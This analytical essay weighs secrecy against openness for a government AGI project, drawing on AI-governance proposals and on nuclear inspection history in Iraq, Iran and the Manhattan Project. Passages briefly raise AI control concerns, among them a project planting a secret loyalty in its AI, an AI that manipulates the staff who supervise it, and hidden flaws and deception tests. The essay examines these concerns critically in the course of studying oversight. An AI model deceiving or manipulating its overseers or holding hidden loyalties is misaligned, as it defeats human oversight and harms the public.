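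Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would start an intense race that the least careful developer might win. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were racing about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

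The answer depends on how well the secrecy works. If Chinese spies can already see inside the project, secrecy mostly keeps out Americans who might help. If security at RAND's Level 5 did keep the spies out, secrecy would provide some real protection in exchange for the reduced scrutiny. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore stronger against today's poorly secured companies than against the highly secure project that Nevo or Aschenbrenner has in mind.

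### A middle course and what it would cost

Kokotajlo does not want companies to publish their model weights, which terrorists could use. Between that and complete secrecy he proposes several measures, and says he is less sure of them than of his diagnosis:

- Chief executives would promise publicly not to train AGI in secret.
- Once a company's AI reached certain test scores, the company would publish the best scores of its internal models.
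- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model that the company was still using internally.
- The company would publish a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its work was not endangering the public. Employees could criticise it online without asking permission.

He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case and looking for hidden faults. They would also make it harder for a small group to seize power unnoticed.

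Kokotajlo admits that hostile groups would learn some things sooner. He thinks people exaggerate this drawback, because China would already know much of this information from spying and because the arguments in a safety case don't help anyone build a stronger model. He seems right about the safety case but less so about the test scores. Competitors would learn from a sudden jump in a company's internal scores that a breakthrough was possible, which might help them raise money to look for it. A rival state considering sabotage could use the same scores to decide when to attack. Even with all the measures in place, the same few people would make the decisions, although they would hear from many more critics first.

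In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team published Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, stress that he means the plan as a proposal, not a prediction.

Plan A's "total research transparency" would be incompatible with almost any classified programme. It would let anyone see nearly everything that an AI researcher can see, including training code, and run the same experiments, though even the researchers would have no access to the weights. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, by an evaluator at METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of AI models, welcomes the idea but acknowledges that companies would lose most of the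 value of their trade secrets and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. A government might accept these losses as part of a working arms-control agreement with China, but it is hard to imagine one doing so while China was threatening to attack its data centres.

### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) considers how merging Western AGI projects into one would affect racing, the concentration of power and the security of the models. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note.

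They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside the single project might still compete and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. The merger would also end some useful competition. A company has reason to look for faults in its competitors' models, to publish safety research that makes it look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A monopoly would have less reason to do these things.

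Merging AI projects could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Combining all the West's computing power might lengthen it, which would leave more time for a pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Hadshar and Davidson add that if a government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, its leaders might find it harder to stop at the critical moment, however long their lead.

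Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they think a merger might provoke more serious attacks, although a single project would have more money and government help to defend itself. If it grew bigger than the separate projects combined, it might give spies more staff and buildings to target.

Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would be closer to the government, and no competing developers would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. The project could also more easily give its AI a secret loyalty to a few people, because fewer independent experts could detect that loyalty. They have seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful.

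Their best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. They stress how unsure they are, and tell readers who feel very confident that a merger would be good that they shouldn't be. Several discoveries would change their view:

- Only a single project can be made secure enough.
- Governments turn out to be unable to regulate a race between companies.
- China would not speed up much in response.
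- Someone designs checks that a powerful project could not escape.

They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater might accept more concentrated power for even a modest reduction in racing.

Secrecy and the number of projects are separate issues. A government could classify three companies' work and forbid them to discuss it with one another. The companies would still race, but they could no longer scrutinize each other's work. Or the government could run one project and let outsiders test its models. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects.

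The government could also share the project with its allies. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies could be safer, more secure and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by big technology firms. Aschenbrenner also wanted allies involved, partly as a check on how the United States used its power. Allied scientists could complain to their own governments, but including them would also give foreign spies more people to recruit.

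### Seven features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse examines how to make a centralised US AGI project less dangerous if it happens, without taking a position on whether it should. The study draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, meaning that the researcher prepared topics but could follow up on whatever came up. It does not give the number of experts, their names or the questions, so readers can't tell how many of them supported each idea. It is best read as a careful design by one author who consulted specialists.

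The table lists the seven safety features and how each would probably fare in a classified programme, which the study itself does not assess.

| Feature | Main provisions | In a classified programme |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous abilities, an emergency line to the president, a channel for dissent | Would work if the people who read the reports had clearance for every compartment |
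| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt training briefly; a longer halt needs senior approval | Could survive, but security officers might object |
| Oversight board | Civilian experts with legal power to forbid training or internal use of a model | Could survive if the right experts got clearance |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Would survive, with little published |
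| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises such as theft of the weights or a threat of war | Would benefit from secret intelligence |
| Verification project | Develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty on AI | Would do best outside the secret core |
| Automated research plan | Limits how far AI may speed up research and what authority it may have | Would survive, but outsiders could not check the limits |

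Fear of sabotage could affect the pause protocols. Hastings-Woodhouse wants even junior staff to be able to stop a training run at once, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A more senior colleague would carry out the instruction, and would avoid contact with the AI while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would have to justify the halt to internal reviewers within about an hour, and the board would make the final decision.

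But an enemy agent could use the same power to delay the project while claiming to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes this problem and offers a weaker version, in which staff would request a pause and reviewers would answer quickly. A project that expected sabotage would probably choose the weaker version. It might also suspect anyone who asked repeatedly, and honest employees would then learn not to ask.

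Employees who dissent would face a similar difficulty. The study recommends a procedure like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power stations. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would examine a complaint and try to resolve it. The employee would remain anonymous and could have a representative speak for them. But in a compartmented project, only four people might have seen a worrying test result, and their manager could easily guess which of them had complained. It might also be hard to find three qualified people outside the chain of command who were cleared to see the evidence.

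The board is the most ambitious feature. Congress would let it block a larger training run or a new internal use of a model, and the riskiest decisions would need more than a simple majority. Technical staff would have to present a safety case before each stage. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Such a board would provide the kind of discipline Aschenbrenner hopes for, but it would also frustrate anyone who had set up the project to reach AGI before China.

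One of the study's crisis plans would require the government to give up some secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that if the project paused because of a credible danger, the United States should tell China, ideally with evidence China could verify, and try to negotiate a treaty. Staff would have to prepare that evidence in advance, in a form that showed the danger without revealing how to build the model. Intelligence agencies already write declassified summaries for companies, but a rival government would want much stronger proof.

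Nearly all the scrutiny in this design comes from people inside the project or cleared to enter it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from independent groups such as METR, which would bring in some outside expertise. But these members could no longer discuss what they saw with most of their former colleagues.

### Three hundred outsiders or thirty insiders

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides need to believe. Suppose a model has one serious hidden flaw, and an open project lets 300 outside researchers examine it. Each has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others. The chance that they all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 95%.

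If a classified project uses 30 cleared insiders, each also with a 1% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. To match the outsiders, each insider would need a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or roughly 9.6%.

Finding the flaw is useful only if the project acts on it. Suppose the open project's managers act on 30% of what outsiders find, and the classified project's commanders act on 90% of what insiders find. The open project would then fix the flaw about 29% of the time, and the classified project about 23%. Most of the outsiders' advantage is gone, and the rest would disappear if each insider had a 1.3% chance of finding the flaw instead of 1%. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

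| Reviewers | Flaw found | Finding acted on | Flaw fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 outsiders | 95% | 30% | 29% |
| 30 insiders | 26% | 90% | 23% |
| 30 insiders, each with a 5% chance | 79% | 90% | 71% |
| 30 insiders who can't see half of all flaws | 13% | 90% | 12% |
| 300 outsiders in 30 groups that think alike | 26% | 30% | 8% |
| 300 outsiders whom managers must take more seriously | 95% | 60% | 57% |

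Insiders may well be more skilled than the example first assumes, because they can see the training code and data, while outsiders often see much less. In Planned Obsolescence, the METR evaluator describes having to send AI companies specific questions and justify each one in advance. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints. Good access could easily make an insider several times as effective as an outsider.

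Clearance rules could cancel some of this advantage by excluding the best reviewers. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that Britain's long and restrictive clearance process can prevent experts who have not lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings. Experts on the dangers of AI are also scarce. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. If a government recruited its 30 insiders for their general standing in AI and then removed everyone who could not get a clearance, it might end up with a loyal group that didn't know which dangers to look for.

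Adding reviewers also helps less if they all make the same mistakes. The METR evaluator saw this while preparing a report on the risk that AI companies would lose control of their models. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the companies' confidential information. When a wider range of colleagues saw it, they raised many new considerations. The group was bound only by commercial confidentiality. Compartmentation could cause such a group to miss even more by preventing even cleared colleagues from discussing their work with each other.

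The adviser who chooses a project's safety methods may also create a blind spot. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that under state ownership officials would decide which technical solutions get developed. He mainly worries about innovation, but the point also applies to safety. If officials backed one method of testing for deception and it didn't work, there might be no competitor using another. Outsiders can also think alike, especially if a company gives them all the same limited access. That is why the table includes a case in which 300 outsiders count as only 30.

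The figures for action are the hardest to defend. Outsiders will send in many false alarms along with the real discoveries, and a busy manager may stop reading them. But on average three of the 300 would find the flaw, and three independent reports are harder to dismiss than one. Outsiders can also tell journalists, customers or legislators. Insiders on a classified project have fewer people they can tell, so the 90% depends almost entirely on their commander. That figure might be realistic for an officer with a clear rule to follow and plenty of time. Kokotajlo would expect a much lower figure from a president who believed that China was about to win.

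In practice, an open project would have insiders as well as outsiders. If it had 30 insiders and acted on 90% of their findings, it would fix the flaw about 45% of the time, assuming the two groups worked independently. With the original figures for outsiders, the classified project can do better than the open one only if its insiders are more likely than outsiders to spot the flaw and its commanders listen to them more than a company's managers would listen to theirs.

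## What happened to nuclear programmes that were attacked or threatened

A threatened government might hide its project or open it to inspection, and we cannot determine which by reasoning about incentives. Governments have faced this choice with nuclear programmes since the 1940s. International inspectors were at work in both Iraq and Iran when other countries bombed their nuclear sites, so we can compare what outsiders could see before and after the attacks.

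A country can get the material for a nuclear bomb by making plutonium in a reactor or by enriching uranium, usually in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Most countries have joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which those without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, checks on these countries by inspecting the sites they declare and accounting for the nuclear material there.

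### Who could see inside Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor that became known as Osirak. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, by the political scientist Dan Reiter, describes how outsiders would have monitored it. French technicians worked at the site all the time and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors were to come every two to four weeks, and would probably have installed cameras before the reactor started up.

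To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move heavy, radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and use more fuel than they could have justified for research. France supplied the fuel and could stop sending it.

Critics of these arrangements pointed out that Iraq had already kept the IAEA out once. After Iranian aircraft bombed the site in 1980 and did minor damage, Iraq told inspectors the building was unsafe and refused them entry for a few months. This briefly reduced outside scrutiny, though some French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

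Covert sabotage had not had this effect. According to Reiter, Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores with explosions at a French factory in April 1979 and may also have murdered three engineers working for Iraq. The Iraqis kept the French at Osirak, perhaps because they could not finish the reactor without them.

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had begun operating. International inspection had not protected it.

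### The secret programme after the strike

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had imprisoned the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979. Three months after the strike, he brought Jafar back to work on a bomb. The nuclear historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in New Statesman, wrote that the new secret programme had its own organisation, staff and money, and that the outside world lost sight of it.

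Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, but does not say how many years the $10 billion covers. The figures come from Jafar and another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, whose reliability other people close to the subject dispute. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to think that Hamza exaggerated. A third scientist, Imad Khadduri, remembered "unlimited resources" after the attack, so a large expansion is believable even if the exact figures are unreliable.

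Iraq stayed in the NPT because Jafar persuaded Saddam that leaving would reveal their intentions, and that it would be better to learn to deceive the inspectors. The IAEA could go on confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq built its weapons programme elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their factories and disguise the heat from them.

Someone who only counted inspections would have missed this change. An AI developer could similarly let auditors test its public models while it trained others in a classified facility.

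Hiding nuclear facilities also helped protect them. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann writes that some Iraqi facilities survived American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War partly because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. Reiter writes that Iran and North Korea learned from the attack on Osirak to disperse and conceal their facilities. An attack on one country can therefore encourage others to hide their nuclear programmes.

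### Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used several new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists from the programme, and found that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects. Braut-Hegghammer called Iraq's pursuit of a weapon before the strike "directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). The strike triggered a covert weapons programme that had not previously existed, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

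Reiter thinks Iraq was already trying to get a bomb, and cites Hamza's story that Saddam ordered one in December 1979. But he thinks the strike did less to delay the bomb. A simple bomb needs at least 5 kg of plutonium. The CIA thought Osirak could make about 1 kg a year in normal use, while the French estimated 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. All three figures assume that nobody noticed the plutonium being made.

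Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the strike the best argued. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into enriching uranium, which raised supply, scientific and engineering problems it could not solve. Secrecy added to these problems because scientists at separate hidden sites found it harder to coordinate.

Reiter answers that Tamsett assumed Osirak could produce 25 kg of plutonium a year, far more than most experts thought it could. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The Iraqis had not yet worked out how to build the weapon itself, a problem they would have faced with or without the reactor. Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 is therefore weak evidence that the strike succeeded.

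Reiter also doubts that secrecy slowed the scientists much. He says Tamsett gives no specific examples, that Saddam had kept scientists apart before 1981, and that some of them shared results at a conference in 1984. Tamsett and Reiter agree that Iraq hid the programme, but it remains uncertain whether hiding it made the engineering worse.

They also leave the reason uncertain. The Duelfer Report, an American investigation of Iraq's weapons quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), cites both the strike and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor as causes. An American intelligence assessment from August 1981 said the raid had limited Iraq's access to material and technical help, but might have increased its interest in a bomb. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021), which reports on that assessment,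 says the war with Iran also helped to end Iraq's work with European nuclear firms.

Iraq began the secret programme in September 1981. France did not insist on supplying a safer fuel until December, and declined to rebuild the reactor only after that. This timing suggests that the attack itself gave Saddam the motive. When the French left, he also lost his main reason for letting foreigners see the work.

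### What a list of attacks can show

Israel's strike on Osirak is one of more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's chapter describes most of them. The attacks include Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, repeated Iraqi attacks on Iran's Bushehr power station in the 1980s, and Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007.

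He also lists attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. President Kennedy considered striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant, but India called the raid off at the last minute.

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, compiled a dataset covering 1941 to 2000. It includes both attacks on nuclear programmes and serious plans to attack them, which gives researchers more cases to analyse but requires them to judge how serious each plan was. Governments keep many plans secret, so the dataset probably omits some.

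According to research that Fuhrmann summarises, states are more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme if they have fought that country before and if its government is highly authoritarian. No democracy without nuclear weapons suffered such an attack, even though Australia, Britain, France and India all considered building a bomb or built one.

This research does not measure whether the targets hid their programmes afterwards. None of the targets was a democracy, and dictatorships tend to keep secrets anyway, so it would be hard to tell how much of any secrecy came from the attack. An American AI project might respond differently from Saddam's scientists.

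There are also fewer useful cases than the list suggests. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, counts arguably only three attacks that singled out nuclear sites, in Norway, Iraq and Syria. Nazi Germany's wartime programme and Syria's reactor were already secret, so neither case involved an open project that could be closed. Syria did bulldoze what was left after the raid, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more.

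That left Iraq as the only one of the three where inspectors had much access to lose, until the bombing of Iran in 2025. If each government had a 50% chance of becoming more secretive for unrelated reasons, both would do so a quarter of the time, so the details of each case are better evidence than the number of cases.

In the same brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and its leaders may want a bomb more than before. She presents this only as a plausible hypothesis. If it also holds for AI, the leading developers would be the least likely to give up after an attack.

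### Iran under threat

Iran has responded to threats both by hiding facilities and by accepting inspections. In 2009 it revealed an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, just before Western leaders announced that they had found it. Iran told the IAEA that it had built Fordow as a backup because other countries were threatening to bomb its main plant at Natanz. This explanation was convenient for a government about to be caught, and a buried plant would also be useful for making a bomb in secret. But Fordow is a rare case of a state saying that a threat, rather than an attack, had made it hide something.

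Around the same time, saboteurs attacked the software that ran Iran's centrifuges, and assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists. Iran still let the IAEA inspect Natanz. As in Iraq before 1981, covert sabotage did not by itself end inspection.

The United States and Israel both kept open the possibility of bombing Iran. Fuhrmann quotes President Obama's phrase "all options are on the table" and a stronger warning from Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept wider inspection in return for relief from economic sanctions. In a resolution reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to check that Iran kept its commitments for their full duration.

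Under the agreement, Iran followed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and places than the basic rules do. Iran also let inspectors monitor the workshops where it made centrifuges. It had followed the Additional Protocol once before, from December 2003 to February 2006, starting nine months after the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq.

The threat of bombing may have helped bring about the 2015 agreement, but Iran was also desperate to escape sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In November 2020 assassins killed Iran's best-known nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and within days the Iranian parliament passed a law to end the wider inspections unless sanctions eased. Those inspections ended in February 2021. Anger over the killing and disappointment over sanctions both pushed Iran to end them, and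 it is hard to say which mattered more.

### What inspectors lost after the bombing

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel's bombing campaign began that day and made the visit impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

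At first the IAEA stopped its own inspections because they had become too dangerous, and IAEA (2025) records that Iran agreed. On 2 July, after the bombing had ended, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume. But Britain, France and Germany had already begun restoring the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 agreement, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the ten-week-old Cairo agreement over. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

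In its February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the IAEA counted 22 declared nuclear facilities. The bombing had left 13 undamaged, and inspectors had since returned to 12 of them. The other was an unfinished power station with no nuclear material. Inspectors had not entered any of the eight damaged facilities or the new plant at Isfahan, whose exact location they did not know.

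In a letter to the agency on 2 February 2026, Iran wrote that past attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections unworkable and incompatible with its security, and that removing the threats would allow further cooperation. The director general replied that Iran's legal duty to cooperate could not depend on their removal.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) shows that by early June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station. Iran had told them nothing about its other facilities, including those that had survived the first attack.

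| Period | Threat or attack | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | The United States had just invaded Iraq | Declared sites, with wider access under the Additional Protocol |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | American and Israeli threats before the 2015 agreement | Declared sites with wider access, plus centrifuge workshops |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Sabotage and the killing of Fakhrizadeh | Declared sites, but not the workshops |
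| June 2025 to February 2026 | Israeli and American bombing | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities and none of the other nine |
| Since February 2026 | More bombing | Bushehr only |

The most worrying gap concerns uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the first attack began. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* notes that this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, and that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it survived. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not checked Iran's for 17 months. Satellite pictures showed vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were doing.

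Iran's response is the clearest evidence that attacks can lead to secrecy. Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites but let them into others, most of which it closed to them after the second attack. The IAEA's reports can show only when Iran refused access. Iran explains why in its letters, but it has an obvious interest in blaming its attackers. It might also be hiding the uranium to bargain with it, or to keep the option of building a bomb.

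Safety alone does not explain Iran's refusals. France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspectors from entering the damaged sites. But the United States had bombed Iran, so Iran was unlikely to accept its view of the danger.

In November 2026 Iran again cited its security and complained that the United States was offering a reward for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). A government that expects more bombing may fear that any visitor's notes could be used to choose targets.

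### When threats led to inspection

North Korea also agreed to inspections after a threat of force. In 1994 the United States considered bombing its nuclear sites, and the defence secretary, William Perry, later said that officials had been prepared to risk war. The two countries instead signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its main nuclear site under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The monitoring lasted until North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002.

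In North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015, the other side had threatened to bomb the programme but had not done so, and it offered something valuable in exchange for inspection. Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had already been attacked. Inspection could not undo the attack, and the attackers did not offer either country enough to make openness worthwhile. The failure of the Cairo agreement fits this explanation, since Iran was losing its relief from UN sanctions at the time.

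Iraq is an important exception, where force produced inspections without much of a reward. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN imposed some of the most intrusive inspections ever carried out, and the inspectors discovered the secret programme. When Iraq obstructed them, the United States fired missiles at one of Iraq's enrichment plants in January 1993. But getting these inspections required a military defeat, which no country could easily inflict on the United States or China.

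Dependence on foreigners may also help to keep a project open. Iraq needed French fuel and technicians, and it hid its weapons work after it lost them. Bushehr, the only Iranian site that inspectors could still visit in late 2026, runs on Russian fuel. The fuel may not be why Bushehr stayed open, because the site is also much less useful for making a bomb than the enrichment plants.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspection of AI projects. The nuclear record partly supports this, as long as the threat is not carried out and comes with a reward. But a state that never carries out its threats might soon lose its leverage, and carrying one out could end the inspections.

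### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Iraqi and Iranian governments controlled their nuclear programmes both before and after the attacks, which changed who could see the work. These cases are therefore evidence that an attacked government may hide a project it already runs, but we cannot infer from them whether it would take over a private company. Saddam could take Jafar out of prison and put him to work, whereas a company's owners might go to court and its engineers might resign.

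The countries with the leading AI projects are also much harder to threaten. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed them, whereas the United States and China could both retaliate with theirs. Officials in either country might take a threat of sabotage less seriously and see less need to hide their AI projects.

Other differences could make AI projects easier to keep secret than nuclear programmes. The NPT gives the IAEA a legal right to inspect, and the agency tells its members every few months what it has been unable to inspect. No comparable treaty covers AI, so a developer could stop admitting outside testers without anyone having to report it. Inspectors also know that 440.9 kg of uranium is missing from their records, whereas copying model weights would leave no such gap.

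The inspectors in Iraq and Iran were looking for bombs, not unsafe engineering. Excluding them made it harder to know what a government intended, but is little evidence of whether its scientists became more or less careful. Evidence about accidents has to come from secret programmes whose governments later opened their files.

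## The record of secret American nuclear programmes on safety, dissent and exchange

The United States has declassified much of the record of its secret nuclear work, so we can see how engineers and officers handled danger with few outsiders watching. The Navy has run reactors since the 1950s without reporting a reactor accident. For much of that time, the Air Force kept missiles on alert bombers even though government engineers had warned that the warheads might not be safe in a fire. Both programmes were highly secret, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the Navy did so much better.

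### What the Army kept from Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, divided its work among several sites. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the much more common uranium-238. The project controlled information through strict compartmentation, as Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox, a chemist who later became Oak Ridge's official historian, remembers that uranium was codenamed "Tuballoy" and that he worked with it under threat of imprisonment.

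When uranium-235 atoms split, they release neutrons that can split more atoms. If enough uranium is close together, this chain reaction keeps itself going. A bare metal sphere needs about 50 kg of uranium-235, but less than 1 kg can be enough when dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons and slow neutrons split the atoms more readily. The radiation from a chain reaction in a vat of solution could kill people standing next to it, though the reaction would not destroy a city.

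In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman tells how Oak Ridge found out about this danger. The plant kept getting its uranium measurements wrong, and his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. The Army at first refused, because it wanted to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified it, and they saw no reason not to.

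The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never have that much purified uranium in one place. But nobody at the plant knew about the effect of water. Segrè discovered the problem only because he was visiting on other business. According to Feynman, the Army responded by complaining that the visit had upset the staff.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much uranium could safely collect in one place, and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found more danger than Segrè, who had noticed a room full of boxes of uranium but missed the boxes on the other side of the wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space the boxes further apart.

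A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining them. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules reliably unless they understood the reasons, and that Los Alamos would otherwise accept no responsibility for the plant. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers designed a new plant that was meant to be safe even if one valve got stuck. When they showed Feynman the blueprints, he wanted to find out whether one symbol was a valve, so he pointed at it and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and realised they had missed a fault.

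Feynman told this story for laughs about 30 years later, and he is its hero. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, and Wilcox's memories support his account of the secrecy. Neither confirms the conversations or how close the plant came to an accident. The story is better evidence of how compartmentation can hide a danger than of how large this danger was. It also gives some support to people who admire military discipline, since one officer could reverse the policy in five minutes.

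Feynman thought secrecy slowed the work as well. At Los Alamos he took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine in three months, which is nine times the rate. Some of the improvement probably came from the change of manager, because Feynman's predecessor had become absorbed in playing with the machines and stopped supervising.

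Knowing the physics did not always prevent accidents. Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946 both died after accidentally starting chain reactions by hand at Los Alamos, where scientists understood the danger well. In 1958, uranium solution drained into a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation. Staff at the plant had known for more than a decade that water allows a chain reaction to start with less uranium.

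Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union the bomb's design, worked at Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss their work much more freely than at Oak Ridge. A security officer could reasonably have concluded that Los Alamos needed tighter limits on sharing information, even though a safety engineer would have wanted looser ones at Oak Ridge.

### Keeping records secret to avoid lawsuits

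Officials can also use secrecy to protect themselves. Doctors working for the Manhattan Project had injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn what the body did with it. In December 1946 the project's former deputy medical director, Hymer Friedell, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients. He thought it revealed nothing that the classification rules protected.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the project the next month, refused. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, recounts that an AEC officer wrote that the report could expose the experimenters and the government to "a devastating lawsuit". President Clinton appointed the committee to investigate the experiments, and it published its findings in 1995.

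In April 1947 O. G. Haywood, a colonel at the commission, instructed it in a memo not to release any document about experiments on humans that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, and to classify such work as secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported the memo when investigators released it.

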